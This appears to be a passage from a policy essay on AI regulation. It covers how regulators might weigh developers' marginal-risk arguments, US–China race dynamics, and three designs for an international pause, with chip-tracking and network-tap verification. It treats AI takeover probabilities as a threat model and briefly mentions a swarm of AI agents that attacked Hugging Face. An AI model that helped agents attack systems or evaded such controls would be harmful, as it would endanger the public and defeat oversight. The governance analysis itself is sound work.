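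Anthropic suggests making the agency go to court before it can impose a remedy, with temporary orders for imminent catastrophes. Anthropic would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and would give developers a fast appeal. The AI Futures Project points out that a limit on computing power is harder to abuse than some other rules, because it applies equally to every company and breaking it leaves clear evidence, whereas an official who wants to favour one company can present the decision as a judgement about risk. This counts against giving an agency wide discretion, but a narrow rule will also stop harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. If the agency does have discretion, one way to limit abuse is to let it refuse on its own judgement, with a quick appeal, but require the agreement of independent evaluators to approve. Bribing or threatening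 the agency wouldn't then be enough to get a dangerous model approved, though it could still get a rival's safe model blocked.

### Can reviewers keep up?

In 2024 Belfield expected each leading company to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. That estimate is already out of date. Amodei compares Congress trying to regulate AI to a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

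Reviews of individual models look more manageable. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year, and each review takes 11 weeks, as long as METR's study of Anthropic. Five teams could just about complete those 220 weeks of work in a year. If the companies submitted models twice as often, the agency would need nine teams. Embedded evaluators could save time by starting before a developer applied. If developers had to wait for the agency's approval, a slow review would delay the model but not the safeguards, so the companies would have a reason to want a well-staffed agency.

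The new law would take longer, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government should prepare now by running trials with companies. It believes the United States could already require companies to slow down with very little setup, and that preparation would mainly make a slowdown cheaper and more effective. The government could therefore start with a simple pause while the agency hired people who could judge a safety case.

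Hiring reviewers may be the hardest part, because the people who could do the job are the ones AI companies most want to employ, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. Requiring reviewers to wait a year or two before joining a developer would protect their independence but make the job harder to fill.

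## What if other companies or countries do not stop?

When a regulator refuses to let a developer continue, the developer can argue that a rival will build the same model anyway, and less carefully. If that is true, the refusal may make everyone less safe.

To check the claim, the regulator would estimate the total risk of a takeover from all developers' models twice, once assuming it grants permission and once assuming it refuses. The difference is the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist anyway. If the total is lower with permission, the marginal risk is negative and the regulator should grant it, however dangerous the model looks by itself. This logic is sound, but one of the two estimates will always describe a decision the regulator didn't make, and the developer has a reason to make its rivals sound reckless.

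### How companies allow for their rivals

The marginal risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards for High or Critical abilities if another developer releases a model with such abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

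These conditions stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of a reckless rival's, but they let it go most of the way. If every careful company had the same clause, the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them, because each could lower its safeguards to just above that company's level.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause by a company without a lead may achieve little, but no company with this policy would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead, and that is when companies are most tempted to skip safety work.

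### An example with two developers

Suppose a careful developer asks a regulator for permission to continue developing its next model, which has a 5% chance of taking control. A rival's equivalent model, due six months later, has a 20% chance, and the regulator has no power over the rival. These numbers are invented, and the two risks are assumed to be independent.

| What happens | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
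|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal; the rival builds as planned | None | 20% | 20% |
| Permission; the careful developer spends its lead on safety work that halves the rival's risk | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Permission; it spends its lead on a better product | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Permission; it spends its lead on safety, but the rival cuts testing to catch up, which doubles the rival's risk before the safety work halves it | 5% | 20% | 24% |
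| Refusal; the rival has less to copy, takes longer and is more careful | None | 14% | 14% |

Being safer than the rival isn't enough to justify permission, because the rival still builds its model and the world then faces both risks. In this example, permission lowers the total risk only if it brings the rival's risk below about 16%. The careful developer therefore has to use its lead for safety work that lowers the rival's risk in time, such as publishing a better training method or helping others defend their computers. The rival could still cancel the benefit by speeding up. If racing raised its risk above about 32%, safety work that halved the risk would still leave it above the 16% threshold.

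The developer would have a much stronger argument if its success meant that the rival never built a model, because the total risk would then be only 5%. But someone would have to stop the rival. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario in which the American government races ahead and uses its AI to take control of AI development everywhere. They consider this unacceptably dangerous because it could lead to war, an authoritarian seizure of power, or loss of control of the government's own AI.

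### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose five companies are each about to train a similar model, and there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover if any of them does. Each company can truthfully say that stopping it alone would not lower the risk. If the regulator accepts this argument from all five, the red line stops no one, even though refusing all five would remove the entire 20% risk.

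Unlike a company, a national regulator can stop every developer in its territory at once, so it should ignore arguments about domestic rivals and consider only developers it can't reach. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because governments exist partly to solve coordination problems. He thinks the difficult cases are international.

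Carlsmith doubts that the incentives always favour racing, even between countries. He gives an example in which your country could do better by going slowly if its rival does too. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If both go slowly and humanity survives, the resulting world is a compromise between the one you want and the one your rival wants. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, to which people often compare AI development, because in that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

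If your rival is racing, racing is better for you too, because getting there first gives you a lower risk and a better outcome. If your rival is holding back, racing gives you a 50% chance of the world you want, while going slowly gives you a 90% chance of the compromise. In that case, if you assign extinction a value of zero, going slowly is better as long as you value the compromise at more than about 56% of your preferred world (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Both countries could therefore settle into racing or into restraint, depending on what each expects of the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt.

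Carlsmith warns that one player who doesn't believe in the danger can undermine mutual restraint, since that player will race regardless. But in his example, predictions about rivals are partly self-fulfilling. If an American regulator assumes China will race and so approves everything, it gives China a good reason to race.

### How long could one country hold back?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A halt would slow Chinese companies because they learn a good deal from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on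 another model's answers. Either estimate is long enough for a 90-day waiting period, but not for decades of research.

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States slow down even if other countries do not, and speed up again if China is about to overtake it. Its proposed limit on each company's risk could also loosen if China accelerated. This is a government version of OpenAI's clause and has a similar weakness. A company that wants a looser limit gains by exaggerating China's progress, so the regulator would need its own information about Chinese models.

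A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined foreign government. If China can copy a model as soon as an American company finishes it, racing gives the United States almost no advantage, and both countries get a more dangerous model sooner. Slowing down could even lengthen the lead if companies used the time to improve their security.

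One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about three months to leak through a connection capped at one megabit per second. A company could put that cap on a research site, but a data centre that serves millions of customers needs a far faster connection. The cap also wouldn't stop an employee from copying the model onto a hard drive, or prevent the leak of a training method that fits on one page.

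Limits on chip exports restrict what a rival can do, even if it has stolen the method. Suppose they leave a Chinese developer with a fifth of an American developer's computing power, and the American developer then stops. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, the Chinese developer could train an equivalent model in about 18 months. Export limits can therefore make it practical for regulators to refuse permission temporarily, but the delay they provide shrinks as software improves.

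### What can inspectors verify?

A longer pause needs an agreement, and neither side will keep it for long if it thinks the other is cheating. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could check now or soon, including how much computing power a country has, roughly where those computers are, and how much of their capacity goes to training rather than to running finished models.

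The two governments would begin by finding the chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement, reports the project's estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a cheating government would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest.

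That second estimate deserves some suspicion. If a country had 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. Working together at about half their maximum speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly two weeks. An intelligence explosion would take far more computing than one such run, because most research computing goes to experiments, but the agreement's safety would depend on how much more.

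Inspectors would next have to find out what the known chips are doing. Racks of chips that train a model together usually exchange large updates to its parameters, while racks that answer customers' questions mostly send text. Inspectors could therefore cap the speed of each rack's connection. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. But researchers are developing ways to train with much less communication, and nobody knows how well these would work for the largest models.

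Another approach is to attach network taps, devices that copy some of the traffic between chips so that inspectors can rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists basic unresolved engineering questions, such as whether splitting the light in a fibre-optic cable leaves a strong enough signal, and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. He wants pilot projects to start with sites that only run finished models. Astral Codex Ten expects the necessary technology to take one or two years. The Institute for Progress proposes that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to build prototypes.

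Governments might prefer chips that report on themselves, but each side would suspect the other of building in a backdoor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think existing commercial designs probably aren't secure enough for this. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 3,000 they would have a 95% chance. That works well against secret training, which needs many chips. But stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time.

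Even exact figures for a model's total training computation, or for the share of chips used for training, would leave gaps. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking these figures won't be enough against a government that cheats in secret. Chip inspections can confirm that a developer trained only what it had permission to train, but they can't show whether a model is safe, so someone still has to judge the safety case.

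### Three international designs

Proposals for an international pause differ most in what it would take to end it.

Forethought outlines the lightest design, an international convention, in a note it describes as work in progress. A panel of leading experts would decide when an intelligence explosion was beginning, using technical benchmarks and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction and resources in space, and could extend the pause.

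The panel avoids having to fix one number years ahead, but experts who disagree about whether an explosion is possible may also disagree about whether it has begun. A one-month pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead, so the United States could probably pause that long and stay ahead. But development would resume by default when the month ends, without anyone having to show that it is safe, and METR needed almost three times as long just to study one company's pace. Forethought accepts that its plan might fail if the leader were only a few months ahead or progress were extremely fast.

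**Plan A.** The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario of what governments should do, rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move nearly all their chips into data centres that both can inspect, where companies keep training models under a capability ceiling. The two governments raise the ceiling together, by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems under heavy guard, and use them to work on alignment.

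A developer may therefore go further when the two governments agree to raise the ceiling. The scenario is vague about how they would agree. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while people use them. American regulators are alarmed because they can't test in advance what such a model will learn, but Chinese regulators think it's fine. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who argue and threaten each other until they agree to a joint ban.

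*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes short of its ultimate sanction, in which each side disables the other's chips. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts could disagree about whether a training method threatens the world. A government might then use the sanction in an unrelated quarrel. One of the plan's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would accept a better procedure if someone found one, and thought that muddling through with inspections would still be a big improvement on the present. That comparison seems right, but a developer applying under Plan A couldn't know what evidence would be enough.

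**A halt.** Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the strictest of the three proposals. Their agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's framework, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24.

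More efficient software would shorten those times. If efficiency tripled every year for about two years, the same 16 chips could train a model equal to today's 10^24 models in about five months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because ideas don't need the buildings and power supplies that chips do.

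Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the halt: years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. These conditions are much closer to a safety standard than anything in the other designs, but they leave the details open. Requiring consensus also raises the same difficulty here as in the Statement on Superintelligence.

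| Design | What stops development | What lets it resume |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's convention | An expert panel declares that the threshold has come | A month passes, unless the convention decides otherwise |
| Plan A | A shared ceiling on capability | The United States and China agree to raise it |
| MIRI's halt | A ban on large training runs and some research | Success in alignment research, scientific consensus, controls on misuse, and a monitored project |

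A demanding condition for resuming development is useful only if the agreement to stop lasts long enough for someone to meet the condition. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's creators give it a 3–15% chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is constant, it is about 6% a year, or 86% over 30 years. A halt lasting decades would therefore need a much more durable agreement than Plan A.

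Carlsmith would adjust the standard for resuming as conditions change, for example if secret projects were catching up. That makes sense when delay is more dangerous than going ahead, but it brings the marginal-risk argument back into the agreement. If either country could relax the standard by citing a secret project that only its own spies had seen, the red line would be no firmer than it is under the companies' policies. Both countries, or inspectors they both trust, should have to confirm the evidence before the standard is relaxed.

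In MIRI's earlier agenda, Barnett and Scher want governments that aren't ready for any of this to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development together if they ever decide to. People who disagree about whether to stop can still agree that stopping should be possible, and much of the work, such as tracking chips, would serve all three designs.

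### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into computers in the other country, the channel could help a government explain that it hadn't ordered the attack, but it doesn't let anyone inspect a data centre.

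The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). China's reaction to the American calls for a slower pace is less clear. Chinese scientists helped to write the Beijing red lines in 2024, but they don't speak for their government. In September, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank", which suggests that they had not slowed down.

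Supporters of Plan A expect China to want an agreement because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. According to the online critique, this may be wrong because China leads in many other areas, including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that an eight-month gap in AI will decide the future. They might then see no reason to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres. In reply, Plan A's side concedes that this would weaken China's case for signing, but points out that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. However, the United States would also have less to offer by then.
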